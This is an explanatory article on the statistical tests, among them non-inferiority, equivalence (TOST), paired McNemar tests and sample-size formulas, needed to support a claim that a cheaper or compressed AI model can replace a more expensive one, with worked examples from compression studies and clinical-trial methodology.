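# Statistical standards for claiming that a cheaper AI model is an acceptable substitute

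## What a substitution claim asserts

A substitution claim is a statement that a cheaper AI model can do the work of a more expensive one without an unacceptable loss of quality. Developers make such claims when they release a small model beside a large one, and vendors make them about compressed versions of well-known models. Users rely on them, often implicitly, when they move a product to a cheaper model. Most of these models are language models, which take in text and produce text, code or actions on a computer. Customers pay for the text a model reads and writes, so anyone with millions of requests a day wants the cheapest model that is good enough. AI companies competed for years to have the best model, but by September 2026 they had turned to competing on cost, as Mills reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (2026).

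The reference model is the model now in use, or the more expensive one. The substitute is the cheaper model proposed to replace it. The usual evidence for the swap is a pair of scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks (items) with a rule for marking each answer. A score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. How strong a claim two similar scores can support depends a good deal on where the substitute came from.

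### Four kinds of substitute

A compressed copy is a smaller version of the reference model. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and developers commonly store each in 16 bits. Quantization, a widespread compression method, rounds these numbers to 8, 4 or fewer bits, so that the model takes up less memory and can run faster. Singh (2026) notes in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that releases of such copies tend to carry phrases like "negligible degradation" or "99.x% recovery". Recovery is the copy's score as a percentage of the reference model's.

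"Lossless" has at least three meanings here. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, separate them by how much compression each one permits:

- Bit-exact compression restores every number perfectly, and gets from 16 bits per number down to about 11.
- "Distribution-lossless" compression keeps the model's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) almost unchanged. Their threshold is 99% agreement when the random choices of the two models line up as well as possible. It takes 5 to 6 bits.
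- "Task-lossless" compression keeps only the benchmark scores within the variation that the original shows from run to run. For some models 3.3 bits are enough.

Even the middle standard falls well short of identity. If each token were an independent draw, two 100-token answers with 99% agreement per token would match completely only about 37% of the time. A score can also stay the same when the answers change. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original on one task. The two models had exactly equal accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right.

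A smaller sibling comes from the same developer as the reference model but has had its own training. Nobody expects it to give the same answers, so "matches" can only mean that the two models score similarly on certain tasks, and the claim applies only to those tasks. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* claimed "similar levels of coding performance" to the larger Claude Sonnet 4 at one-third the cost. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes Haiku 4.5 as "matching Sonnet 4's performance on coding, computer use, and agent tasks". Neither claim covers translation, for example.

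Other sibling claims are looser. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* describes that model's performance as "close to that of Opus 4.8", and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as close to "the frontier intelligence of Claude Fable 5 at half the price". There is no agreed limit on how large a gap counts as "close", and the word can cover a mixture of gains and losses. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), a review of the Opus 5 release, Opus 5 is more prone to hallucinations (confident false statements) than Fable 5 and recalls facts less well, and current benchmarks may not fully capture the differences between the two.

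A substitution claim can be ambiguous even when it includes a number. *OpenAI, Mistral AI release new hardware-efficient language models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini came within 5% of the full GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks, one for programming and one for computer use. If the larger model had scored 60, "within 5%" could mean a score as low as 57 (5% of 60) or 55 (five percentage points).

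A developer makes a distilled model by training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's outputs on a set of prompts. The two models should therefore agree well on similar prompts, but agreement on other kinds of prompts needs separate evidence. A benchmark that resembles the training prompts will tend to overstate how well the substitute does in general.

The last kind of substitute is another developer's model, which has different training data and behaves differently. Here the claim often rests on a composite index, an average over several benchmarks. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported that an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi scored 46 on such an index, the same as xAI's Grok 4.7. Two models can reach the same average with quite different strengths. There is also much less reason to expect untested behaviour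 to match than there is with a lightly compressed copy of the original model, so the evidence for the claim has to come almost entirely from the tests.

### What 50 items can show

Suppose a company tests a reference model and a substitute on 50 customer questions each. The reference model answers 40 correctly (80%) and the substitute answers 35 correctly (70%). The net difference, the reference model's score minus the substitute's, is 10 percentage points.

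The company cares about all the questions its customers might send, and the 50 are only a sample. Another 50 would have produced somewhat different scores. This variation is called sampling error. Its typical size is the standard error, which for a score *p* on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That comes to 5.7 points for the reference model and 6.5 for the substitute. If each model answered its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(5.7² + 6.5²), or about 8.6 points.

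A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from −7 to 27 points, so the substitute might be slightly better than the reference model or much worse.

An ordinary significance test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that the two models are equally good. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if that hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant only when the p-value is below 0.05. In the example it is about 0.25, so the company would report "no significant difference" despite an observed loss of ten points.

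Such a test can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which means the company announces a difference that does not exist. The 0.05 threshold holds the rate of these errors to about 5%. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which means the company misses a real difference. The threshold does not limit type II errors in this way, and they are common when there are few items. If the true scores were 80% and 70%, a test of this size would miss the loss about four times in five. Even if they were 80% and 60%, it would miss the loss about two times in five.

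The same problem occurs in real evaluations. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) compares eleven models on questions about Mexican regulations. In one comparison on 135 items, one model correctly answered nine items that the other missed, and the other correctly answered two that the first missed, a gap of about five percentage points in accuracy. The p-value was 0.065. Reporting this result only as "not significant" would be correct but would leave out the gap.

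Failing to find a difference does not prove that the difference is small. In *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues (2012) point out that cutting the number of participants makes an insignificant result more likely but doesn't make the two treatments more alike. If insignificance counted as proof of equality, researchers could make equality easier to prove by recruiting fewer participants. The mistake is common. They reviewed 16 studies that claimed a remote health service was no worse than the traditional one, and seven of these had only tested for a difference and found no significant one. Four of the seven had not defined how large a difference would count as worse.

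### Better, no worse, or the same

The remedy is to change the null hypothesis. An investigator first declares a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and then chooses one of three questions. In the table, *d* is the true net difference and *m* is the margin, both in percentage points. A positive *d* means the substitute is worse.

| Question about the substitute | Null hypothesis | Interval for *d* that supports a "yes" |
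| --- | --- | --- |
| Superiority: is it better? | The models are equally good (*d* = 0) | Wholly below 0 |
| Non-inferiority: is it not unacceptably worse? | It is worse by the margin or more (*d* ≥ *m*) | Wholly below *m* |
| Equivalence: is it the same within limits? | The difference reaches the margin in one direction or the other (*d* ≤ −*m* or *d* ≥ *m*) | Wholly between −*m* and *m* |

In the non-inferiority and equivalence rows, the null hypothesis is that the claim is false, and the data have to reject it. A small test therefore makes the claim harder to establish. With a margin of 5 points, the company's interval of −7 to 27 is too wide to support any of the three conclusions, or to show that the substitute is unacceptable.

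A substitute can be both acceptable and demonstrably worse. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), an introduction to non-inferiority for medical researchers, describes a trial with a margin of 3 in which the interval puts the loss between 1.5 and 2.7. The whole interval lies below the margin, so the new treatment is non-inferior, but it also lies above zero, so the new treatment is worse. Benchmarks with thousands of items can easily produce this result, and a buyer should then hear both conclusions.

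If a developer tries to show that a model is better and fails, Schumi and Wittes allow a claim of non-inferiority instead, provided that the investigators fixed the margin beforehand, because both conclusions come from the same interval. Kummervold and colleagues are stricter and want the aim of showing non-inferiority to be clear from the outset. On either view, a developer who picks the margin after seeing the scores has not shown non-inferiority.

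Most substitution claims are claims of non-inferiority, because a customer who switches to save money will not complain if the cheaper model turns out to be better. Equivalence suits compressed copies, at least when the promise is that nothing has changed, because an unexpected gain in score is also a sign of change. But equivalent scores do not show that the answers are the same. Singh's 128 cases would pass as equivalent on their observed accuracies, even though the underlying answers differed.

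### Where the questions came from

Non-inferiority and equivalence testing developed in clinical trials. The simplest way to show that a drug works is to test whether it is superior to a placebo, an inert treatment. This can become unethical once an effective treatment exists. For example, investigators cannot give cancer patients a placebo when an existing therapy is known to prolong life, so they have to compare the new drug with that therapy.

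A new drug often doesn't need to be more effective than the old one, because it may be worth having if it costs less, causes fewer side effects or is easier to take. Schumi and Wittes give the example of tuberculosis, where investigators might accept a slightly less effective drug in return for a simpler dosing schedule. Makers of generic drugs want to show instead that a copy behaves in the body like the original, neither weaker nor stronger, and statisticians were publishing methods for such "bioequivalence" trials by the 1970s. The parallel with AI models is fairly close. A compressed copy of a model resembles a generic drug, and a cheaper model from the same family resembles the new drug with the simpler schedule.

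If a trial without a placebo group finds that two drugs perform alike, perhaps both work, or perhaps neither would have beaten a placebo in that trial. Schumi and Wittes trace much of the US Food and Drug Administration's 2010 draft guidance on non-inferiority trials to this worry. A trial needs assay sensitivity, the ability to reveal a real difference if there is one, and similar results alone cannot establish it.

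### What carries over to AI models

The margin and the null hypothesis work the same way for AI models as for drugs, but models are much easier to study than patients in one respect. In a typical drug trial, each patient receives only one of the treatments, so the two groups differ by chance before treatment begins. Two models can answer the same items without affecting each other's answers. An item that is hard for both then puts neither at a disadvantage, so the comparison is usually much more precise than in the company's example, where each model answered a separate draw of questions.

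Repeated runs are also cheap. Most language models choose their words partly at random, and Helcig and colleagues put the resulting variation in the scores of uncompressed models at about 1%. An evaluator can average out much of this variation by running each item ten times, whereas a doctor cannot repeat a course of treatment in this way. But repetition reduces only the noise in the answers. If a test has 50 items, running each one ten times does not reduce the error that comes from having picked those 50.

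The placebo is harder to replace, because models have no natural equivalent of "no effect". Regulators use the old drug's advantage over placebo to judge how much of that advantage a new drug may lose. To make the same judgment about a model, an evaluator has to choose a baseline, such as random guessing (which earns 25% on questions with four options), an older model, or the same work done without AI. A five-point loss is small compared with a 55-point advantage over guessing. But if the baseline is last year's cheap model, and it was only six points behind the reference model, the same loss gives up nearly all the advantage the customer was paying extra for.

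## The paired test, step by step

The company in the earlier example tested each model on its own 50 questions. Suppose it had given both models the same 50, and the scores had again come out at 40 and 35. It would then also know, for each question, whether the models agreed. A paired comparison starts by sorting the items into four groups:

| | Substitute right | Substitute wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
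| **Reference model right** | 33 | 7 |
| **Reference model wrong** | 2 | 8 |

The 33 items that both models got right add equally to both scores, and the eight that both got wrong add to neither, so the gap of five correct answers comes from the other nine. In the formulas below, *b* is the number of items that only the reference model got right (7), *c* is the number that only the substitute got right (2), and *n* is the total number of items (50). The observed net difference is *D* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 10 points. Churn is (*b* + *c*)/*n*, or 18%.

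Different tables can produce the same two scores. Five losses and no gains would also give 40 and 35, and so would 15 losses and 10 gains. The net difference is 10 points every time, but five losses with no gains is much more consistent evidence of a difference than 15 losses with 10 gains.

### The standard error of a paired difference

To see how much this matters, give each item a value: 1 if the substitute loses it, −1 if the substitute gains it, and 0 if nothing changes. The average of these values is *D*. Squaring them turns every −1 into a 1, so the average of the squares is the churn. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and averaging over *n* independent items divides it by *n*:

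variance of *D* = (churn − *D*²)/*n*

The standard error is the square root of this. For seven losses and two gains it is √((0.18 − 0.01)/50), or 5.8 points, compared with 8.6 when each model had its own questions. The 95% interval runs from −1 to 21 points instead of from −7 to 27. With five losses and no gains the standard error would be 4.2 points, and with 15 losses and 10 gains it would be 9.9.

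How much pairing helps depends on how often the two models succeed on the same items. If their successes were independent, the company would expect about 12 losses and 7 gains, and the standard error would again be 8.6. A compressed copy's successes are far from independent of the original's. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) give a score of about 50% and churn of about 10% as typical for compressed copies, and calculate that ignoring the pairing then overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. An overstated error can hide a real loss. It also makes a good substitute less likely to pass a non-inferiority test, so an honest vendor has as much reason as a sceptical customer to want the paired analysis.

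### Testing against a margin

To reject the hypothesis that the true loss is *m* (the margin) or more, the evaluator works out how far the observed loss falls below *m*, in standard errors:

*z* = (*m* − *D*)/standard error

If the true loss were exactly *m*, *z* would exceed 1.645 in about 5% of repetitions, and less often if the loss were larger. An evaluator who declares non-inferiority only when *z* exceeds 1.645 will therefore pass an unacceptable substitute at most about 5% of the time. Equivalently, the substitute passes if *D* + 1.645 standard errors, which is an upper limit on the loss, is below the margin *m*.

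Showing equivalence requires a second test in the other direction, hence the name "two one-sided tests", or TOST. The second test requires *D* − 1.645 standard errors to be above −*m*. Both tests succeed exactly when the whole interval *D* ± 1.645 standard errors lies between −*m* and *m*. This is a 90% confidence interval, since it leaves out 5% at each end.

With a 90% interval, the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%, because the true difference cannot be beyond both margins at once. If the substitute is really worse by *m* or more, it can be declared equivalent only if it passes the first test by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the second test as well cannot raise that risk.

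*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) reports both forms of the test, the interval and the p-value, for an experiment on AI tutors for mathematics with 530 dialogues in each condition. One pair of conditions differed by 0.6 points, with a 90% interval from −3.6 to 4.7. At a margin of 5 points, its TOST p-value, which is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, was 0.039. Another pair differed by 2.1 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 6.2 and a p-value of 0.119. Only the first interval fits inside the margin, and only the first p-value is below 0.05. All 15 pairs passed at a margin of 10 points, compared with three at 5 points. These tests treated the conditions as independent samples, so they lost any precision that pairing would have added.

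Medical studies sometimes produce paired data too. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a stroke study in which every patient receives one ward round by video link and another in person on the same day, and the investigators mark each assessment as correct or incorrect. The paper uses the variance formula above. The standard test, which the statistician Nam proposed, refines this formula slightly by calculating the standard error as if the true loss were equal to the margin. Tango's method gives the matching interval. The refinement makes almost no difference with thousands of items, but for the company's 50 questions it changes the 90% interval from 0.4–19.6 points to 0.1–20.8 points.

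### McNemar's test looks for a loss

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is the best-known test for a two-by-two table of this kind. It has a different null hypothesis, that the two models are equally accurate. If they are, an item on which they disagree is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the number of losses behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's original version compares (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) with a standard distribution. Kübler and colleagues instead calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, and count only an excess of losses as evidence, because a developer checking a compressed copy wants to know whether it got worse.

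For the company, the chance of at least seven heads in nine tosses is 46/512, or about 9%, so the loss is not significant by the exact test. Both of the 90% intervals just given lie barely above zero, but they rely on approximations that are rough with only nine disagreements. The company has not shown that the cheaper model is worse, and it is far from showing that the model is non-inferior at a margin of 5 points.

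Singh calls the two tasks detection and certification, and found that most public comparisons of compressed models achieve neither. Among 1,398 comparisons involving community-made copies of models from 2023, 26.5% showed a detectable difference, 4.9% passed an equivalence test at 2 points, and 69.2% did neither. Among 309 comparisons of newer copies from one vendor, detectable differences fell to 6.1% and passes rose to 17.2%, but 77.7% still did neither. The counts imply that 11 comparisons across both sets showed a detectable difference and also passed the equivalence test.

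The two results are compatible, as in the medical trial described earlier. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compares each model's scores in the two languages on 900 matched items. All 12 models passed a paired TOST at 10 points. McNemar's test also detected differences of at most 4.8 points for four of them, which the paper describes as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The claim of practical equivalence depends on accepting a 10-point margin. At a margin of 4 points, a model with an observed gap of 4.8 could not have passed.

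Items on which the models agree have no effect on McNemar's test, and Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to produce a disagreement, to save computing time. Removing them does affect a comparison with a margin, because a margin is a share of all the items. If there are 199 more losses than gains across 25,282 items, the net difference is 0.79 percentage points. Removing 10,000 items on which the models agree raises it to 1.30 points. Anyone who trims a benchmark this way has to divide the net difference by the original number of items before comparing it with a margin.

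### Thirteen compressed copies

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran McNemar's test on 13 compressed copies of four open-weight models: two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1. The 25,282 test items came from six benchmarks covering reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction-following. For the 70B model they left out the mathematics benchmark, which left 20,282 items, because a problem in reading the answers gave even the uncompressed model a score near zero.

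On the pooled items, seven of the 13 copies were significantly worse than their originals. The smallest detected loss was 0.29 points, in a copy of the 70B model. The largest was a drop from 57% to 18%, in a 4-bit copy of the same model. The team attributed this drop to a probable bug in the software that ran the copy, because a spot check with other software showed a much smaller one. The test applies to the model and software together, which is also what a customer gets.

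They compared their results with two rules of thumb from earlier work, and neither did well. One treats a loss of up to 2 points as negligible, and the other treats churn of 5% or more as a sign of damage. Storing the 8B model's cache (its working record of the text so far) in 8 bits lowered the score by 0.79 points, which is negligible under the first rule, but the one-sided p-value was 0.00002. Storing the model itself in an 8-bit format called FP8 produced 8.7% churn, compared with 9.0% for the cache, so both would count as damaged under the second rule. Yet the FP8 copy's gains and losses almost cancelled out. Some churn occurs even without compression, so churn alone cannot show that a model has got worse.

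Kübler and colleagues set no margins. The intervals and non-inferiority verdicts in this table are calculated from their published counts, with a one-sided error rate of 5%. The first three rows cover the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last covers a copy of the base version whose makers pruned it (set many of its numbers to zero) and then trained it by distillation.

| Copy | *b* | *c* | Net difference (points) | Standard error | 90% interval | Non-inferior at 0.5, 1 or 2 points? |
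| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP8 | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.19 | −0.35 to 0.26 | At all three |
| 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.48 to 1.10 | At 2 only |
| 4-bit | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | 0.22 | 1.37 to 2.10 | At none |
| Pruned | 2,981 | 2,325 | 2.59 | 0.29 | 2.12 to 3.07 | At none |

The FP8 copy is also equivalent to the original at 0.5 points, because both ends of its interval lie inside the margin. The copy with the 8-bit cache is detectably worse, but non-inferior at 2 points. It fails the test at 1 point even though its observed loss is only 0.79, because the data are compatible with a loss of 1.10.

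The 4-bit copy fails at 2 points in the same way. A reader who compared only its estimated loss of 1.73 points with the margin would have accepted it, but its interval straddles the margin, so the evidence is inconclusive. Testing more items might show that it is non-inferior. The pruned copy's whole interval lies above 2 points, so its loss is unacceptable by that standard. By the same calculation, ten of the 13 copies are non-inferior at 2 points, and four of those ten are also detectably worse.

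These verdicts hold only for this mixture of items, nearly half of which come from a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro. On the 5,000 mathematics items alone, the 8-bit cache lowered the score by 2.0 points, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 2.9. A customer who wanted the model for mathematics could not call the 8-bit cache non-inferior at a 2-point margin.

### A 5% or a 2.5% risk

The 5% error rate is a convention, and drug regulators prefer a stricter one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires a 95% interval for both non-inferiority and equivalence claims, which leaves out 2.5% at each end. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, notes that the CONSORT reporting guidelines for clinical trials allow a one-sided error of either 2.5%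 or 5%. One argument for the stricter rule is that researchers can then use the same interval for the non-inferiority claim and for an ordinary two-sided test of whether the new treatment is worse.

The labels are easy to mix up because a "5% TOST" goes with a 90% interval, while a 95% interval goes with a one-sided error of 2.5%. The choice hardly matters for the Llama copies. Using the 95% interval instead of the 90% one raises the upper limit for the 8-bit cache from 1.10 to 1.16 points and changes no verdict in the table. The choice matters more in small tests. In the comparison on Mexican regulations described earlier, the two-sided p-value was 0.065. If the model with nine wins to two had been the reference model and the evaluator had planned a one-sided test for a loss, the p-value would have been 0.033, significant at 5% but not at 2.5%.

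A 5% level seems reasonable for a routine product decision, and the stricter level requires roughly a quarter more items for the same chance of success. An evaluator should choose between them before seeing the interval, for the same reason that the margin has to be set first.

### Partial credit and repeated runs

The paired method also works for the many tasks that aren't scored simply as right or wrong. A summary might earn 0.7 out of 1, or a model might solve a problem in six runs out of ten. The evaluator subtracts the substitute's score from the reference model's on each item. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*n*. The evaluator then calculates the interval and compares it with the margin as before.

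For small or oddly distributed sets of scores, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. If the two models are equally good, it should not matter which score on an item belongs to which model. The evaluator therefore swaps the scores at random on some of the items, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a loss at least as large as the observed one. Like McNemar's test, this tests for a loss. To test against a margin, the evaluator can first subtract *m* from every difference, but the shuffling then relies on the differences being spread evenly around the margin. With several hundred items or more, the interval is simpler.

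Converting graded scores to right and wrong discards information. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Kübler and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with accepted ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.2% and a 4-bit copy scored 55.3%, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001. When they counted every answer above 0.5 as right and the rest as wrong, the p-value rose to 0.042.

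If each item is run several times, the runs should first be averaged into one score per item. If ten runs of each item came out the same, counting them separately would multiply *b*, *c* and *n* by ten and shrink the standard error by a factor of more than three without adding any information. Kübler and colleagues averaged 24 runs per item for OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. An 8-bit cache lowered its score by 0.16 points (p = 0.39). Limiting its context window to 32,000 tokens lowered the score by 7 points, which the test detected easily.

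The opposite mistake is to average over the items and then test the run averages. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared two ways of prompting models to solve puzzles, one of which encouraged longer reasoning. They ran each three times and applied TST with a 5-point margin to the three pairs of averages. The prompting that encouraged longer reasoning scored only about one point higher, and the test indicated equivalence. But all three runs used the same puzzles, so the spread between the averages leaves out the error from the choice of puzzles.

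Guo and colleagues acknowledge this. They had set the models to answer without deliberate randomness, and they write that the runs are not independent samples, that a paired test on individual puzzles would be stronger, and that readers should treat the equivalence as "suggestive". They could not run that test because they had not kept the results linked puzzle by puzzle, which would have taken no extra effort. A test of three averages cannot establish their conclusion, but it may well be right, since with 2,000 puzzles and scores near 28%, even an unpaired 90% interval would extend only about 2.3 points to either side.

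### Items that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume that the items are independent, but often they are not. A reading test may ask ten questions about each passage, and a coding benchmark may take many tasks from one project. If the substitute misreads a passage, it may lose several items at once, and those losses are weaker evidence than the same number spread over different passages.

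Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed clustered standard errors for this situation. In a paired comparison, the evaluator takes each item's difference, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each passage. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared passage totals, divided by *n*. When losses tend to occur together within passages, the totals are larger and the standard error grows. If all ten questions on a passage always change together, the clustered standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, cites Miller in stating that the correction can exceed a factor of three when the groups are repeated answers to the same item.

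*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* shows how to specify all this in advance. The study tested whether AI could replace one of the two people who read each scan. The investigators fixed a 5-point margin for both missed cancers and false alarms, set the one-sided error at 2.5%, and used a paired variance that allowed for clusters of scans read by the same pair of people. They would then use a version of McNemar's test for clustered data to test whether the AI was better, but only if it passed the first test.

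### A Bayesian version

None of these tests gives the probability that a substitute is acceptable. A p-value of 0.13 against a 1-point margin does not mean there is an 87% chance of a loss below 1 point. To calculate that probability, an evaluator needs a prior, which describes how plausible each possible result was before the test. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, an updated set of probabilities.

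For the two-by-two table, the simplest prior treats every combination of the four proportions as equally plausible. For the averages, this is equivalent to adding one imaginary item to each cell. The company's table would then have eight losses and three gains among 54 items, which moves the estimated loss from 10 points to 9.3. The posterior probability that the true loss is below 5 points is roughly one in four. With 25,282 items, four imaginary ones make no visible difference. The probability that the 8-bit cache loses less than 1 point is about 87%, and the probability that the 4-bit copy loses less than 2 points is about 88%.

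An evaluator who accepts a substitute only when the probability of an acceptable loss exceeds 95% will reach nearly the same verdicts as the one-sided test at 5%, at least with a large sample and a neutral prior. Using the probability also lets a customer choose a different threshold. An 88% chance of an acceptable loss may be enough for a change that is easy to reverse.

The method is also worth considering for small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal-approximation intervals when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and proposes Bayesian intervals instead, including a version for clustered questions. But the prior has more influence in small samples. The "neutral" prior above puts the expected disagreement rate at half of all items, which is far too high for a lightly compressed copy. A prior based on earlier copies would be more realistic,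 but a vendor could also pick one concentrated on differences near zero, which would assume much of the conclusion. The prior should therefore be declared before the test, along with the margin.

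## How many test items a claim needs

The company that tested two models on the same 50 questions could not show non-inferiority at a margin of 5 points. It could have worked out beforehand roughly how many questions it needed. That number depends on the margin, the churn and the true difference between the models. The company chooses the margin but has to estimate the other two.

### The planning formula

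The substitute passes the non-inferiority test if *D* is more than 1.645 standard errors below the margin *m*. Suppose the two models are equally good, so that *D* varies around zero from one sample of items to the next. If *D* is normally distributed, it is less than 0.842 standard errors above zero in 80% of samples. For the substitute to pass at least 80% of the time, *m* must therefore be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors.

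Statisticians call this chance of passing the test's power, and 80% is a common target. If the true difference is zero, the standard error is √(churn/*n*). Setting *m* equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

items = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / *m*²

with churn and *m* as fractions, so that 2 points is 0.02. The squared constant is about 6.18. The company's churn was 18%, so a margin of 5 points would take about 445 questions, nine times as many as it used. Halving the margin quadruples the cost: at 2.5 points the company would need about 1,780.

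A real loss raises the number further. If the true loss is *δ*, then *D* varies around *δ*, and *m* − *δ* replaces *m* in the formula. With churn of 10% and a margin of 2 points, the requirement grows as follows:

| True loss (points) | Items for 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,550 |
| 0.5 | 2,750 |
| 1 | 6,180 |
| 1.5 | 24,700 |
| 1.9 | 618,000 |

The number of items needed grows without limit as the substitute's true loss approaches the margin, because a substitute whose true loss equals the margin is supposed to fail 95% of the time however many items the evaluator runs. Assuming a true difference of zero is reasonable for a good compressed copy but optimistic for most smaller models from the same family. Developers of those models should base the number of items on the loss they expect.

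*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) describes a test that was slightly too small. It compared 4-bit copies of coding models with more precise versions on 542 tasks, at a margin of 3 points. The p-values for non-inferiority, adjusted for the number of tests, were 0.051, below 0.001 and 0.051 at three model sizes. By the formula, before that adjustment, 542 tasks give 80% power at 3 points only if churn is below about 8% and the copy performs as well as the more precise version. The investigators also chose the margin after seeing the data, which weakens even the one significant result.

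### Churn in the public record

Singh's 1,707 public comparisons, which cover models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters, are the best source of churn figures for compressed copies. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median absolute net difference of 2.2 points. The ratio was almost the same for the community-made copies of 2023 models (13.7% and 2.6 points) and the newer copies from one vendor (4.8% and 0.9 points).

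The two models had exactly equal scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they answered different items correctly. Median churn across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, a compressed model missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered another 34 that the original had missed.

Gains and losses largely cancel, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer can change to only one right one. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) explains this by the gap in probability between the model's preferred option and the next, which is usually large when the model is right and tends to be small when it is wrong. A slight disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers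 on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. Somewhat more than a third of changed wrong answers typically become right, which is enough to offset most of the losses.

The ratio of five depends partly on the size of the tests. Of Singh's comparisons, 1,311 each cover a single MMLU subject. With 150 questions and 14% churn, two equally good models will typically differ by about 2 points by chance. More items would shrink that difference without changing churn. For the FP8 copy of Llama 3.1 8B discussed earlier, which was tested on 25,282 items, churn was more than 200 times the net difference.

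Small tests also help explain why only 121 of the 1,707 comparisons (7%) could support a claim of equivalence at a margin of 2 points. On a subject with 100 questions, one gain and one loss are enough to push the interval past 2 points. The full MMLU test has 14,042 questions, which at 14% churn would give a good chance of showing equivalence at a margin of about 0.9 points, provided the copy had lost nothing. So the low pass rate reflects the splitting of benchmarks into small parts more than the size of the full benchmarks.

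### Item counts, and a correction

Singh used the planning formula to calculate how many items various benchmarks need at a margin of 2 points, and says these item counts give 80% power for equivalence. They give about 60%. An equivalence test can fail because *D* comes out too high or too low. With the constant 0.842, each happens 20% of the time when the true difference is zero. Both cannot happen at once, so the substitute passes the remaining 60% of the time.

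For 80% power, each kind of failure may happen only 10% of the time, so 1.282 replaces 0.842. This raises the squared constant from 6.18 to 8.56 and multiplies the number of items by about 1.39. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) likewise divides the permitted failure rate between the two sides only when the true difference is zero, since a real difference makes failure on one side much less likely. Singh's shortcut also appears in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a 2015 review.

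Singh's counts are correct for non-inferiority, which most substitution claims need. The table shows them beside the corrected counts for equivalence, assuming each benchmark's median churn and a true difference of zero.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Median churn | Items for non-inferiority at 2 points | Items for equivalence at 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24 | 4.8% | 749 | 1,037 |
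| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (everyday reasoning) | 23 | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,961 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1,311 | 14.0% | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| All 11 benchmarks | 1,707 | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The correction can change which tests a benchmark is large enough for. GSM8K has 1,319 test items, enough for the non-inferiority test in the table but too few for the equivalence test. The correction also reverses Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more items than certifying equivalence within a margin of the same size. For an ordinary two-sided test, the squared constant is (1.960 + 0.842)², or 7.85, so detection needs more items than non-inferiority but fewer than equivalence.

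These are medians, so half of the comparisons had more churn. For the middle half of the GSM8K comparisons, the non-inferiority requirement ranges from 619 to 3,068 items. A developer with no better information should plan for the upper figure.

### Why churn matters more than difficulty

GPQA is the harder of the two multiple-choice exams in the table. The original models had a median accuracy of 37% on it, compared with 49% on MMLU, yet it needs only about a third as many items. Singh concludes that the number of items needed depends on churn rather than difficulty. The formula supports this, since it does not include accuracy. If an evaluator ignored the pairing, the variance would depend on accuracy alone, and the two benchmarks would need almost the same number of items: 7,233 for GPQA and 7,727 for MMLU.

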